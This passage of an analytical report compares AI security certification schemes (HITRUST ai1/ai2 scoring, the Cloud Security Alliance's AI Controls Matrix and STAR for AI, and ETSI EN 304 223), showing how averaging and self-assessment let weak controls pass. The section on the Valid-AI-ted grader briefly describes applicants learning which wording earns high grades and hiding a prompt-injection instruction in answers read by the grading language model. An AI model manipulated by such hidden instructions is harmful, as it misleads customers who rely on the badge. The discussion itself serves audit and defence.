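Policy, Procedure and Implemented are worth 75 points together, and 83% of 75 is 62.25. This is close enough to the pass mark of 62 to suggest that HITRUST expressed one standard on two scales, although it doesn't say so. Neither the Handbook chapter that sets the marks nor the launch advisory gives a reason for 83 or 62. Even if HITRUST derived one mark from the other, that wouldn't explain why about five sixths of the available points is enough, rather than 70% or 95%.

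The equivalence holds only for firms that do equally well on documents and in practice. The three invented firms below each have 44 applicable requirements and leave out the optional levels.

| Firm | ai1 average | ai2 average |
|---|---|---|
| Has done everything for 37 requirements and nothing for seven | 84.1, pass | 63.1, pass |
| Has complete policies and procedures, but earns only 75% for implementing each requirement | 75, fail | 65, pass |
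| Has fully implemented every requirement, but relies on unwritten practice | 100, pass | 48.75, fail |

The firm with good documents but incomplete controls passes the assessment that sounds more demanding and fails the simpler one. In ai2, 35 of the 75 compulsory points are for documents, and these can make up for missing protection. HITRUST argues for crediting documents because a mature control is more likely to keep working. It cites a 2017 Forrester Consulting paper, published through the identity software company Centrify, which found that the most mature organisations had about half as many breaches as the least mature. That paper covered identity and access management, so it is weak evidence for letting a written procedure offset a missing input filter, though written steps do help when the only engineer who knows how the filter works leaves.

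The optional levels weaken the equivalence further. Suppose the review vendor, with its 55 points for threat modelling, has its own staff check all seven elements every year and uses a documented process with two of the three features to deal with every problem they find. In a worked example in the Handbook, HITRUST awards this combination 25% for Measured and 75% for Managed, which adds 2.5 and 11.25 points and brings the requirement to 68.75. The vendor now clears 62, though it still carries out only six of the seven elements. The checks may lead to repairs, but they raise the score before any repair is made.

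An example in HITRUST's 2020 guide scores almost exactly the r2 pass mark. An academic hospital requires encryption on every portable device that handles protected information. It has encrypted its Windows laptops and smartphones, but not a limited number of Macs, because researchers resisted. Its software can report which devices are encrypted, but executives lost interest in the reports. The hospital gets 15 for Policy, 15 for Procedure, 30 for Implemented, 2.5 for Measured and nothing for Managed. The total is 62.5, although HITRUST prints it as 62.25. If every requirement scored the same, the hospital would pass an r2 today.

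### What an average lets through

An applicant with 44 applicable requirements can score zero on seven of them and still pass ai1 if it gets full marks on the other 37, which gives an average of 37 × 100 ÷ 44, or 84.1. An eighth zero lowers the average to 81.8, which fails. The limit is also seven in ai2 without the optional levels, where seven zeros give 63.1 and eight give 61.4. If the applicant also had full marks for the optional levels, Measured and Managed, on every requirement it did implement, it could have 16 zeros and still pass with 63.6.

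The limit barely changes with the type of system. A firm with a rule-based model and 27 requirements can score zero on four of them and still pass either assessment. The two assessments give different results only at 41 requirements, the number for a generative model with neither sensitive data nor a secret design. With seven zeros, that firm would pass ai2 with 62.2 but narrowly fail ai1 with 82.9. If all 55 requirements in the latest version of the scheme applied and the pass marks stayed the same, a firm could score zero on nine and still pass.

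Those zeros could fall on the protections most specific to AI. A firm could score zero on all seven requirements for model robustness and filtering and still reach 84.1 through its inventories, logs, encryption, backups and other measures. The review vendor would then have no filter between a stranger's review and its model. Real weaknesses are probably more scattered, but neither the ai1 average nor the domain averages, which exclude AI requirements, would prevent this outcome.

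The ai2 has more protection against a cluster of zeros, since every domain must average 62 with its AI requirements included, but it sets no minimum score for any single requirement. If all the other requirements in a domain score 75, a domain of ten can pass with one zero and a domain of twenty with three. A domain would need at least 41 requirements to pass with all seven zeros. However, the AI requirements fall in 12 domains, so the zeros could be spread out, and seven domains with one zero each would need only six requirements apiece. High scores on general controls can therefore offset low scores on AI controls in the same domain.

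### When a low score needs a repair plan

HITRUST's other safeguard is the corrective action plan, a firm's dated commitment to fix a shortfall on a requirement it did not fully meet. Whether a shortfall needs a plan depends on the requirement's own score and on its "control reference", the heading in the HITRUST CSF that groups related requirements. A shortfall that doesn't need a plan is called a "gap", and the firm doesn't have to fix it.

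In an e1 or i1, a requirement needs a plan if it scores below full marks and its control reference averages below 80. HITRUST applies the same logic to ai1. A zero would count as a gap that needs no plan only if at least four requirements under the same control reference had full marks. Most of the seven zeros would therefore probably need plans, although the certificate would still be issued on time.

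The r2 has more conditions for requiring a plan. The requirement must score below 71, its implementation must be incomplete, r2 certification must require its control reference, and that control reference must average below 71. A firm that has fully implemented a control never needs a plan for it, however poor its documents are. The rules for plans are therefore stricter about implementation than the pass mark is. The firm in the table with good documents and 75% implementation would pass ai2 with 65 on every requirement, but because 65 is below 71, every requirement could need a plan.

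If a requirement needs a repair plan but scores 62 or more, HITRUST allows the applicant to accept the risk instead of carrying out the repair. The applicant must first analyze in writing the risk's likelihood, its impact and any mitigating controls. As the rule is worded, the firm with 65 throughout could do this for every AI requirement, and the hospital could do it for its unencrypted Macs. A firm that scores zero on a requirement must plan the repair.

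Each plan lists an owner, the actions to be taken, their status and a completion date. The status can be "Not Started", and the Handbook's chapter on plans sets no deadline. A firm can therefore be certified while a required control is known to be entirely missing, as long as it has a plan to address the gap.

### Who judges the applicant

The main judge is the external assessor, a HITRUST-authorised firm that the applicant chooses and pays. People who hold HITRUST's practitioner credential must work at least half the hours spent on the assessment. The assessor must test every applicable requirement by inspecting documents, watching the control in operation or running technical tests, not just by interviewing people.

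HITRUST requires assessors to sample at least 25 days for a control that staff perform daily and at least two quarters for a quarterly one. An automated control needs only one test on each system, provided the assessor checks both the setting and how the system applies it. For example, if the limit is 60 queries a minute, the assessor could confirm the number in the settings and then check that the system refuses the 61st query, but this wouldn't show whether 60 is low enough.

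A new control must run for 90 days before the assessor tests it, and a new policy or procedure must be in place for 60 days. The AI model must also satisfy a 90-day rule, which could be difficult for a firm that changes models every couple of months. After certification, HITRUST treats a change of model as a possible "significant change" that may require more testing.

Judging the AI requirements takes knowledge that many security auditors have not needed before. HITRUST expects the assessor's team as a whole to understand types of AI model, development tools, common attacks, relevant regulation and the security guidance cited in its requirements. It recommends no particular professional certificate in AI because the subject is so new. Teams should have experience of assessing AI systems, but a team without any can consider putting a letter on file that explains how it made up for this, for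 example through training. HITRUST also tells applicants to check an assessor's experience themselves, which leaves some of the quality control to the party with the most to gain from an easy assessment.

HITRUST then reviews the assessor's work. Its analysts repeat the assessor's tests for a sample of requirements, chosen according to risk, and take a separate sample from the AI requirements. They also read every repair plan and every claim that a requirement does not apply. Those claims need checking because removing a requirement that would have scored zero raises the average without improving security.

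If the analysts find serious problems, the assessor may have to lower scores across the whole assessment, add evidence or start again. If the assessment fails a second time and the applicant doesn't successfully appeal, HITRUST closes it and issues no report. HITRUST says the review examines whether the testing supports the scores, and does not decide whether the applicant's environment deserves certification. A score of zero therefore needs no correction if the evidence properly supports it.

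### What happens after the certificate

An AI certificate lasts as long as the general certificate it is added to. HITRUST offers a shortened reassessment for some renewals but excluded ai1 because it adds fewer than 60 requirements. A firm that renews ai1 must therefore have all its AI requirements tested again each year.

An ai2 certificate runs its full term only if the firm passes an interim assessment by the first anniversary. The assessor retests one randomly chosen requirement from each domain, a sample of the AI requirements, and every requirement that needed a repair plan. HITRUST can withdraw the AI certificate and leave the r2 in place if only the AI controls have deteriorated.

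The interim assessment is also the first formal check on the repairs. HITRUST normally expects the firm to have started or finished at least half its plans. Opening a work ticket or writing a project plan doesn't count as progress, but minutes of a meeting about how to fix the problem can. HITRUST judges the AI certificate separately, so a firm with seven plans for AI requirements would have to start four. The other three zeros could remain untouched for a year without breaking the rule, although HITRUST may demand more depending on the number and complexity of the plans.

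A firm must notify HITRUST once it has confirmed a security event in the certified environment, or after 60 days of investigating a suspected one. HITRUST then checks whether the requirements involved scored lower at the time of the failure than at certification. If they did, it may suspend or revoke the certificate. On a literal reading of this rule, there would be no decline if the attacker came in through a control that had already scored zero at certification.

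### Should strong controls make up for weak ones?

Parts of HITRUST's Handbook suggest a stricter rule than its pass marks. HITRUST states that applicants must implement every requirement to achieve "a minimally acceptable level of residual risk" when it explains how a firm may substitute one control for another. By that standard, a firm with seven zeros carries too much risk on the day it receives its certificate. The repair plans reduce this conflict but don't remove it, because the firm may not have fixed anything by then.

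The objection to averaging is that an attacker can choose where to attack. If the review vendor has excellent backups, encryption and inventories but no filters, someone who hides an instruction in a review doesn't have to get past any of those protections. Averaging lets their high scores offset the low score for filters, even though they can't do the filters' job.

For some threats, controls are partly interchangeable. An attacker who wants to copy a model has to obtain access, send many queries, learn from the answers and avoid notice. Access restrictions, a query limit, less precise outputs and monitoring each make one of those steps harder, so a firm that lacks one of them may still be reasonably safe if the others are strong. This is a fair argument for letting controls offset each other within a single threat, but it doesn't justify averaging over all 44 requirements, which lets good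 backup scores offset a missing defence against prompt injection.

Averaging also allows for error in the scoring. If a firm met all 44 requirements, and the assessor had a 98% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the rest, the firm would get a perfect result only about 41% of the time. A rule that demanded full marks would therefore fail more than half of such firms because of the assessor's mistakes. It would also put great pressure on the assessor to find a reason to raise a low score, since a single one would lose the client the certificate. With averaging, a zero on one requirement lowers an ai1 applicant's score by 2.3 points and probably leads to a repair plan, so the firm has less reason to hide the weakness.

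That honesty helps customers only if they see the full report. HITRUST issues the report along with a certification letter, and supplies a version of the letter without the scope details so that firms can limit what they share. A customer who accepts the letter alone learns that the average was high enough, but has to ask for the report to find out whether the zeros were for the inventory or the input filters.

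The AI average also gives every requirement the same weight, so a missing inventory lowers the score as much as a missing input filter. HITRUST could keep the average but add a minimum score for a few requirements, or give some of them more weight, as the US programme for defence contractors does. A minimum on input filtering would stop the review vendor from passing with no filters, while a firm with an incomplete inventory could still pass and complete it later. Choosing the critical requirements is difficult because they differ between systems. An input filter matters much more when strangers write the text that a model reads than when a rule-based program takes figures from a company's own staff. HITRUST could choose the critical requirements for each applicant by using its existing questions about model type, data and secrecy, and adding one about who supplies the inputs.

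## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

HITRUST publishes its pass marks, so outsiders can work out how far an organisation can fall short and still pass. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit best known for its guidance on cloud computing, has a much longer list of AI controls, called the AI Controls Matrix, but has announced no comparable pass mark. Its assurance programme based on the matrix is STAR for AI (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk). Organisations answer a questionnaire about the controls, and the Alliance posts their answers in a public registry. At the higher levels, a language model grades the answers and an outside auditor is also involved.

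### A cloud matrix with AI controls added

The Alliance built its AI Controls Matrix by adding to its Cloud Controls Matrix, an existing list of controls for cloud services. The 2025 version had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports that the June 2026 version has 247, still in 18 domains, and includes everything in version 4.1 of the cloud matrix. Seventeen of the domains come from the cloud matrix, one of them under a new name. The eighteenth, Model Security, has 13 controls on topics such as poisoning and the protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some AI controls are in the older domains, such as application security, which now includes controls on checking a model's inputs and outputs and on setting boundaries for AI agents.

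HITRUST started from threats and removed any measure that concerned IT systems in general. The Alliance mostly did the reverse, keeping a general list of controls and attaching AI threats to it. The matrix therefore also covers data centres, staff, laptops and business continuity, so an organisation can use it without a second set of requirements. The Alliance also wrote new controls for AI, which reduced the risk of overlooking new attacks, but most of the domains still follow the structure of cloud security.

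Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) treats the material accompanying the new version as more important than the four extra controls. That material includes a questionnaire, implementation and auditing guidelines, and mappings to other documents.

### What the Alliance records about each control

CybersecTools' *Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix* lists five labels that the Alliance gives every control: control type, applicability and ownership, architectural relevance, lifecycle relevance and threat category. The control type shows whether only AI needs the control or cloud services need it anyway. Architectural relevance is the technology layer, such as network, storage or application. The lifecycle phases run from preparation to retirement.

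The nine threat categories are model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, failure of the model or service, insecure supply chains, insecure apps or plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. These categories are fairly coarse. Model manipulation covers both evasion and prompt injection, which often need different defences, while loss of governance is a management failure that can happen without an attacker. The labels show which categories a control is relevant to, but not how much of each threat it removes. An organisation can use them to find the controls relevant to model theft, but it needs its own threat model to decide whether those controls are enough.

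The ownership label matters most when several companies supply parts of one system. The Alliance distinguishes five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider (which links models to other services), application provider and AI customer. More than one role can share a control. In the earlier example of a vendor that uses GPT-4o to summarise customer reviews, OpenAI is the model provider and the vendor is the application provider. A hotel chain that buys the reports would be an AI customer.

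The same control can mean different work for each of them. One control calls for independent assessments at least once a year. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the providers should hire qualified assessors, while the customer should read the provider's audit report and look for gaps that affect its own use. The hotel chain might find that the audit left out the service it buys.

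This division also gives some guidance to the job board whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot, because AI customers have their own implementation guidelines. The job board can't get a HITRUST certificate for that practice, and following the guidelines may not get it a STAR for AI listing either, because STAR for AI is for organisations that build, deploy or embed AI in the services they offer.

### How the mappings count gaps

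The Alliance compares each of its controls with the contents of another document and records no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. Bregkou gives these totals for version 1.1:

| Document compared with the matrix | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
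| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Every row adds up to 247, the number of controls in the matrix, so a gap is something that the other document lacks. The 85 full gaps for the EU AI Act are controls with no counterpart in the Act, such as measures for data centres and laptops. The counts don't show how much of the Act the matrix covers. The table leaves out any duty in the Act that the matrix omits, so a firm could carry out all 247 controls and still breach such a duty.

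Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) in 2021. It adds AI criteria to C5, the office's catalogue for cloud services, much as the Alliance added AI controls to its own cloud list. This shared design helps explain why 85% of the Alliance's controls show no gap with AIC4. Because AIC4 is older than the term "prompt injection", this overlap also suggests that much of the matrix is established cloud security. Bregkou expects organisations that already meet AIC4 or C5 to need few more controls. This seems optimistic for those that meet only C5, which was written for cloud services in general.

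The result is almost the opposite for AI 600-1, NIST's generative AI companion to its risk framework. Bregkou calls its 110 full gaps expected, because NIST deliberately leaves subjects such as data centre security and encryption key management to other publications. Similarly, 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern general company security, which its owner leaves to other standards. The remaining seven are AI-specific and include secure storage formats for models and tests of AI incident response.

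The ISO/IEC 42001 row is harder to explain. That standard also leaves technical security to another document, yet the Alliance found only five full gaps. One would expect many more by the reasoning it applied to NIST. The mappers may have accepted broad duties, such as treating AI risks, as covering quite specific controls. They may also have given some credit for related standards. Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive and co-founder, says in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* that the mapping for version 1.0 pointed to controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion ISO/IEC 27002 that might close partial gaps.

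Even by the Alliance's own count, 102 of the matrix's 247 controls go at least partly beyond ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO auditor won't necessarily have tested the other 145 either.

### One control: securing the interface to a model

A query limit would fit most naturally under the API Security control (AIS-08). An API is the interface through which other software sends queries to a model. The control calls for "processes, procedures, and technical measures to secure APIs", with a review at least once a year or after significant changes.

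The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give auditors two steps for this control. Auditors first verify that the measures exist and address permission to use the model, the handling of access keys, injection attacks or model theft, and the protection of training data and outputs. They then verify that the provider carries out the reviews. Neither the control nor the audit steps mention a query limit. The Alliance leaves the choice of measure to the provider and its auditor, whereas HITRUST names a query limit but doesn't specify how strict it must be.

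For example, Provider A might allow each account 60 queries a minute. Provider B might set no limit, but forbid copying in its contracts and alert staff when an account sends an unusual pattern of queries. An auditor could reasonably accept both, but a stricter one could decide that B can only detect theft, not slow it down, and reject its evidence. The open wording lets providers adopt better defences without waiting for a new edition of the matrix, but it makes the result depend heavily on the auditor's knowledge of model theft.

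The audit steps for other controls are more demanding. For input validation (AIS-09), the auditor should confirm that the provider regularly has people attack the model with hostile prompts (red teaming), uses the findings to improve its filters, and measures whether the filters work. This comes much closer to testing the protection than asking whether a filter exists. But the control lets providers filter inputs "as necessary" and according to their own policies, so a provider with a lenient policy has a lower standard to meet.

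ISO/IEC 42001 leaves a larger gap around the interface. If Provider A held only that certificate, an auditor would have examined how it assesses AI risks, assigns responsibility for them, chooses treatments and reviews the results. The provider could show a risk assessment that lists model theft, a named engineer in charge and minutes from the annual review, even if old access keys still worked or the 61st query in a minute still got an answer. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit would probably come closer to the problem because that standard covers access and technical security, but it doesn't specifically address copying a model through its answers. AIS-08 requires the auditor to examine the interface and ask about model theft in particular.

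### The levels of STAR for AI

Every level starts with the AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire, or AI-CAIQ, which turns the controls into questions (320 in version 1.1). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025) gives the example "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" and includes space for applicants to justify their answers and provide evidence.

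The Alliance opened the programme in October 2025 with Level 1, a published self-assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) also let organisations post ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the registry in preparation for Level 2, and Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had already done so. Level 2 followed on 20 November, with Microsoft and Zendesk as its first holders. The Alliance has since widened the routes to it:

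| Level | What the organisation needs | Who checks its answers about controls |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A completed AI-CAIQ | Nobody before publication |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted badge | An AI-CAIQ that passes automated grading | A language model |
| Level 2, November 2025 | An AI-CAIQ that passes automated grading, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A language model |
| Level 2, now | An AI-CAIQ that passes automated grading, and third-party assurance by one of four routes | A language model and, on the ISO routes, a certification body |

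The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists the four routes as ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or SOC 2, a report in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. These options have changed since August 2026, when *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026), an auditor's guide to the two schemes, stated that Level 2 required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Alliance's *Zero-to-Hero* (2026), a guide for applicants from the same month, also treated that standard as a prerequisite. The Alliance now offers a route through ISO/IEC 27001 alone.

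An applicant on that route has no certified AI management system, so the assessment against the matrix is the only part that addresses AI specifically. The route isn't obviously weaker for security, because ISO/IEC 27001 covers technical protections.

Further additions are due in 2027. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a planned annex to the matrix, with pilot assessments and assessor training in the first half of the year. In the second half, the Alliance intends to add public registry entries and publish a report on controls for catastrophic AI risk.

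### How a language model grades the answers

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced its automated grader, Valid-AI-ted, in June 2025 for its cloud questionnaire and extended it to the AI questionnaire in November. A large language model compares the applicant's answers with a scoring guide based on the Alliance's guidance, then grades each question and each domain. Only the applicant sees the detailed report. Applicants that pass get a badge to show in the registry and on their websites.

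Under the June terms, Alliance members could use the service for free and submit as often as they liked. Non-members normally paid $595 and could revise and resubmit up to ten times.

The Alliance's announcements don't give the pass mark. In November the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) promised the AI badge for "a passing score". RegScale (2025), a compliance software company, reported scoring 97.7% on the cloud questionnaire, so the grader evidently produces percentages, but we can infer little about the minimum from one high score. Software companies can get the scoring guide and the model's instructions by licensing the cloud matrix. A customer who sees only the badge can't calculate things like how many controls an applicant could lack and still pass, which is possible with HITRUST's published marks.

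The grader works from what the applicant has written. It can detect answers that are blank, vague or irrelevant, that contradict each other, or that omit who is responsible. This helps customers, who otherwise have to interpret self-assessments of widely varying quality on their own. But suppose two providers both write, "Our gateway refuses more than 60 queries a minute from any account, and the security team reviews the limit every January," and one of them switched the limit off in March to please a large client. A language model has no basis for grading their identical answers differently.

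Repeated attempts add to the problem, because an applicant who gets a low grade may install the missing control or may only describe the existing one better. If the ten resubmissions also apply to the AI questionnaire, a non-member could see 320 grades on each of 11 attempts, or 3,520 in all, which is ample material for learning which wording earns high grades. The grader also processes text written by an applicant who wants a high score, which is the usual setting for prompt injection. An applicant could try to hide an instruction in an answer, although publication of the answers would make this risky.

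Publication also discourages false answers, because customers, competitors and former employees can read the claims in the registry, and a company that lies there leaves a record. Publication deters less when the claims concern internal settings that outsiders can't observe, which may include the query limit if nobody outside the company tests it.

The Alliance has described what the badge means in two ways. At the June launch, it said the grader gave assurance that an applicant had "achieved a robust security baseline". In its November announcement, it said more carefully that the AI badge meant a self-assessment had met benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". Written answers can support the November description reasonably well, but the June description also requires evidence from the system itself.

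*Valid-AI-ted* (Reavis, 2025) gives scale and consistency as the main reasons for using a language model. The registry already held more than 4,000 assessments, and providers could get comments on each control in minutes instead of waiting weeks for a manual check. Reavis wants the grader eventually to read configuration data, audit logs and monitoring feeds as they change, which would catch the provider that switched off its limit in March.

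### Why Level 2 began with a management system certificate

The Alliance chose ISO/IEC 42001 for the first Level 2 because the certificate already existed and some companies held it. Reavis called the arrangement "a pragmatic on-ramp" and the resulting recognition "provisional". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) argued that organisations needed guidance immediately, while the industry was still learning to manage AI risks, developing ways to assess them and forming a consensus on governance. Waiting for a complete audit method would have left customers with only self-assessments.

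It applied the same reasoning to incomplete controls. An applicant could answer "YES" for a control with minor gaps if it recorded the gaps, a plan to repair them and a target date. These plans resemble HITRUST's corrective action plans, but here the applicant decides whether a gap is minor. For example, a less careful applicant might record that a query limit doesn't yet cover one old interface but call the gap minor even if most queries passed through that interface.

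A management system certificate doesn't show that any particular control works. It has some security value, because auditors look for evidence that the firm's risk process operates, and a firm that regularly reviews its controls is more likely to find a broken one. But in the first version of STAR for AI Level 2, the certification body examined the management system and a language model examined the applicant's written answers. Neither had to test whether a control in the matrix worked, so an applicant could pass both checks with a query limit it had described but not implemented.

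The public descriptions did not always make this clear. Reavis called the recognition "provisional" in August, but it had become a "certification" in the November announcement, where a Zendesk executive described it as "independently validated assurance". Vaiti (2025) was more exact in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, writing that the Alliance had recognised that Microsoft's questionnaires met its benchmarks for completeness, clarity and governance maturity.

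The Alliance has since acted on much of the objection. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says that ISO/IEC 42001 shows "the management system exists", and that the matrix adds controls that have been implemented and assessed. The Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (March 2026) sets rules for certification bodies that assess the matrix during an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit. An auditor who follows the guidelines for AIS-08 would now have to look for Provider A's measures against model theft, whereas the original Level 2 relied on Provider A's description of them.

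Auditors also score groups of controls with a maturity model, which the Cloud Security Alliance introduced that month in its *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026). The document's public summary says the scores help auditors judge how effectively an organisation implements and manages its controls, and find areas for improvement. The summary gives no minimum score for a certificate, so customers can't tell whether strong business continuity could make up for weak model security, as strong backups can make up for missing input filters under HITRUST.

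Under the November 2025 rules, a company could reach Level 2 without anyone outside it testing any of its controls against the matrix. A customer who finds a Level 2 listing in the registry should therefore check the listing's date and how the company qualified.

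## The European baseline standard ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI writes standards but does not certify organisations against them, unlike HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance, which do both. It has more than 900 member organisations and is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards organisations. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, sets security requirements for AI systems intended for deployment, including generative AI. Its threshold is nominally stricter than HITRUST's because a firm has to meet every mandatory provision that applies to it. But ETSI worded many provisions so broadly that an assessor has to decide what counts as meeting them.

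### From government guidelines to a European Standard

The standard grew out of government guidance. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US agency CISA and agencies from other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, aimed mainly at providers of AI systems. The UK government followed with a voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security, which went through a global consultation in 2024, according to Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service.

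The government intended the code to become an international standard. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the code as the basis for the ETSI specification TS 104 223. *Polish presidency AI workshop*, a set of slides by Cadzow, the chair of ETSI's committee on securing AI, also traces the specification to the British consultation.

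ETSI published TS 104 223 in April 2025 and a companion document, TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in May. The guide's introduction repeats much of Sotiropoulos's introduction almost word for word. EN 304 223 followed in December, with 13 principles and 72 provisions, the same numbers that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported for the April specification.

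The text gained standing when it became a European Standard, because national standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard. EN 304 223 remains voluntary, and following it does not by itself establish compliance with the EU AI Act, which has a separate security standard in draft.

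### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

Each provision's number shows its place in the standard. In 5.2.2-2, for example, 5.2 is the development phase, 5.2.2 is the second principle in that phase, and the final 2 marks that principle's second provision. The table counts a provision under "shall" if it contains that word at all.

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
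| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design the system for security | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
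| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **49** | **23** |

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. In its guide, ETSI expects organisations to follow the recommendations unless they are inappropriate, for instance because of the type of model. A firm therefore needs a reason to skip a recommendation, but EN 304 223 contains no general duty to record that reason.

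The difference between "shall" (a requirement) and "should" (a recommendation) matters a great deal for monitoring and testing. The standard requires a firm that runs an AI system to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs, so a firm could meet the requirement without reading them. Developers are required to test a system before they release it, but the standard only recommends using independent testers and checking whether the model's outputs let users reverse engineer it.

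ETSI assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy or maintain it. Data custodians control data permissions and data integrity. End-users work with the system, and affected entities are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly. One organisation can have several roles. In the earlier example, OpenAI is the developer of GPT-4o, while the vendor that built a review-summarising system around it is both a developer and a system operator.

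Employees of the hotel chain that buys the reports are end-users. ETSI gives end-users only one requirement of their own, to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. The job board's staff who paste CVs into a chatbot are also end-users, so this is one of the few provisions that would clearly apply to them.

### What the references prove

ETSI lists references at the head of 11 of the 13 principles, drawing on 21 documents in total. These include guidance from NIST, the NCSC and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and publications from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia. OWASP's AI Exchange appears under ten principles, the NCSC guidelines under seven, MITRE's ATLAS under five and ENISA's framework under four. NIST's classification of attacks appears only under the principle on evaluating threats.

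In the April specification, ETSI classed all 21 documents as normative references, "necessary for the application" of the specification. Taken literally, this meant a firm needed Cisco's responsible AI framework and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to apply it. EN 304 223 has no normative references and lists the same 21 documents as informative, so they may help a reader but conformity does not depend on them.

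In NIST's terms for mappings, ETSI's list of references is a plain crosswalk, and it is coarser than other schemes' mappings. HITRUST cites particular bullet points for a requirement, and the Cloud Security Alliance grades the gap between each control and another document, while ETSI links a whole group of provisions to whole documents. For example, the six provisions of Principle 6 cover subjects from access to the model to plans for handling incidents, but all share the same five references. A reader can't tell which reference supports which provision, or whether a firm that meets a provision has done everything the other document recommends.

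The list is also weak evidence of independent agreement, because the standard derives in part from the NCSC guidelines and a resemblance between the two reflects that origin. The list omits the UK code on which ETSI based the text, although the definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code" without identifying it.

Some references fit poorly or are out of date. The only reference for Principle 11, on security updates, is 2020 guidance on auditing AI from the UK's data protection regulator. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST's classification, although NIST had replaced it nine months before EN 304 223 appeared. The list gives no date for the AI Exchange or ATLAS, so under ETSI's rules the latest version of each applies.

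Principles 10 and 13 have no references, but they may have support elsewhere. For disposing of data and models under Principle 13, for example, ETSI's guide cites NIST's guidelines on wiping storage media.

ETSI (2026) says the references are meant to support implementation and harmonisation with other standards. They serve that purpose well enough as a reading list. The guide is more useful for tracing requirements to threats, because it gives related threats, example controls and sources for each provision. It illustrates the provisions with four kinds of organisation: one building a chatbot on another company's model, one running a fraud detection system, a commercial provider of a large language model, and a small developer of an openly available one.

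### The provision on query limits

Provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers that offer an API to external customers or collaborators to apply controls that mitigate attacks through the API. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of access to the model, which makes it harder for an attacker to reverse engineer the model or to "overwhelm defences to rapidly poison" it.

The requirement is to mitigate the attacks, so a developer can conform without a query limit. Provider A in the previous section, which limits queries, can easily argue that it conforms to 5.2.2-2. Provider B relies on alerts and a contract clause against copying. The alerts probably count, because ETSI lists behavioural analysis of API use among its example measures. The contract clause is weaker evidence of conformity, because an attacker can ignore it.

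EN 304 223 also doesn't specify how strong the control must be. For the commercial provider of a language model, ETSI's guide suggests a limit of "X requests per minute per user" but gives no value for X. Even a limit of 10,000 queries a minute would mitigate extraction slightly. An assessor could reject such a high limit if the provision required "appropriate controls", as the guide quotes it, but the standard requires only "controls".

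Provision 5.2.2-2 also covers only APIs, although an attacker can script queries through a chatbot's web page and ETSI notes in the guide that rate limits can be relevant to user interfaces. For an openly available model, ETSI marks rate limiting as "not applicable" in the guide, which makes sense because attackers can query a private copy.

ETSI connects query limits with data poisoning and lists ATLAS among the references for Principle 6, but MITRE does not make that connection. A reference is therefore weak support for any one provision. ETSI's position makes sense for a model that keeps learning from what users submit, because an attacker can poison it through the API and a limit slows the attack.

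### Threat modelling as the applicant's duty

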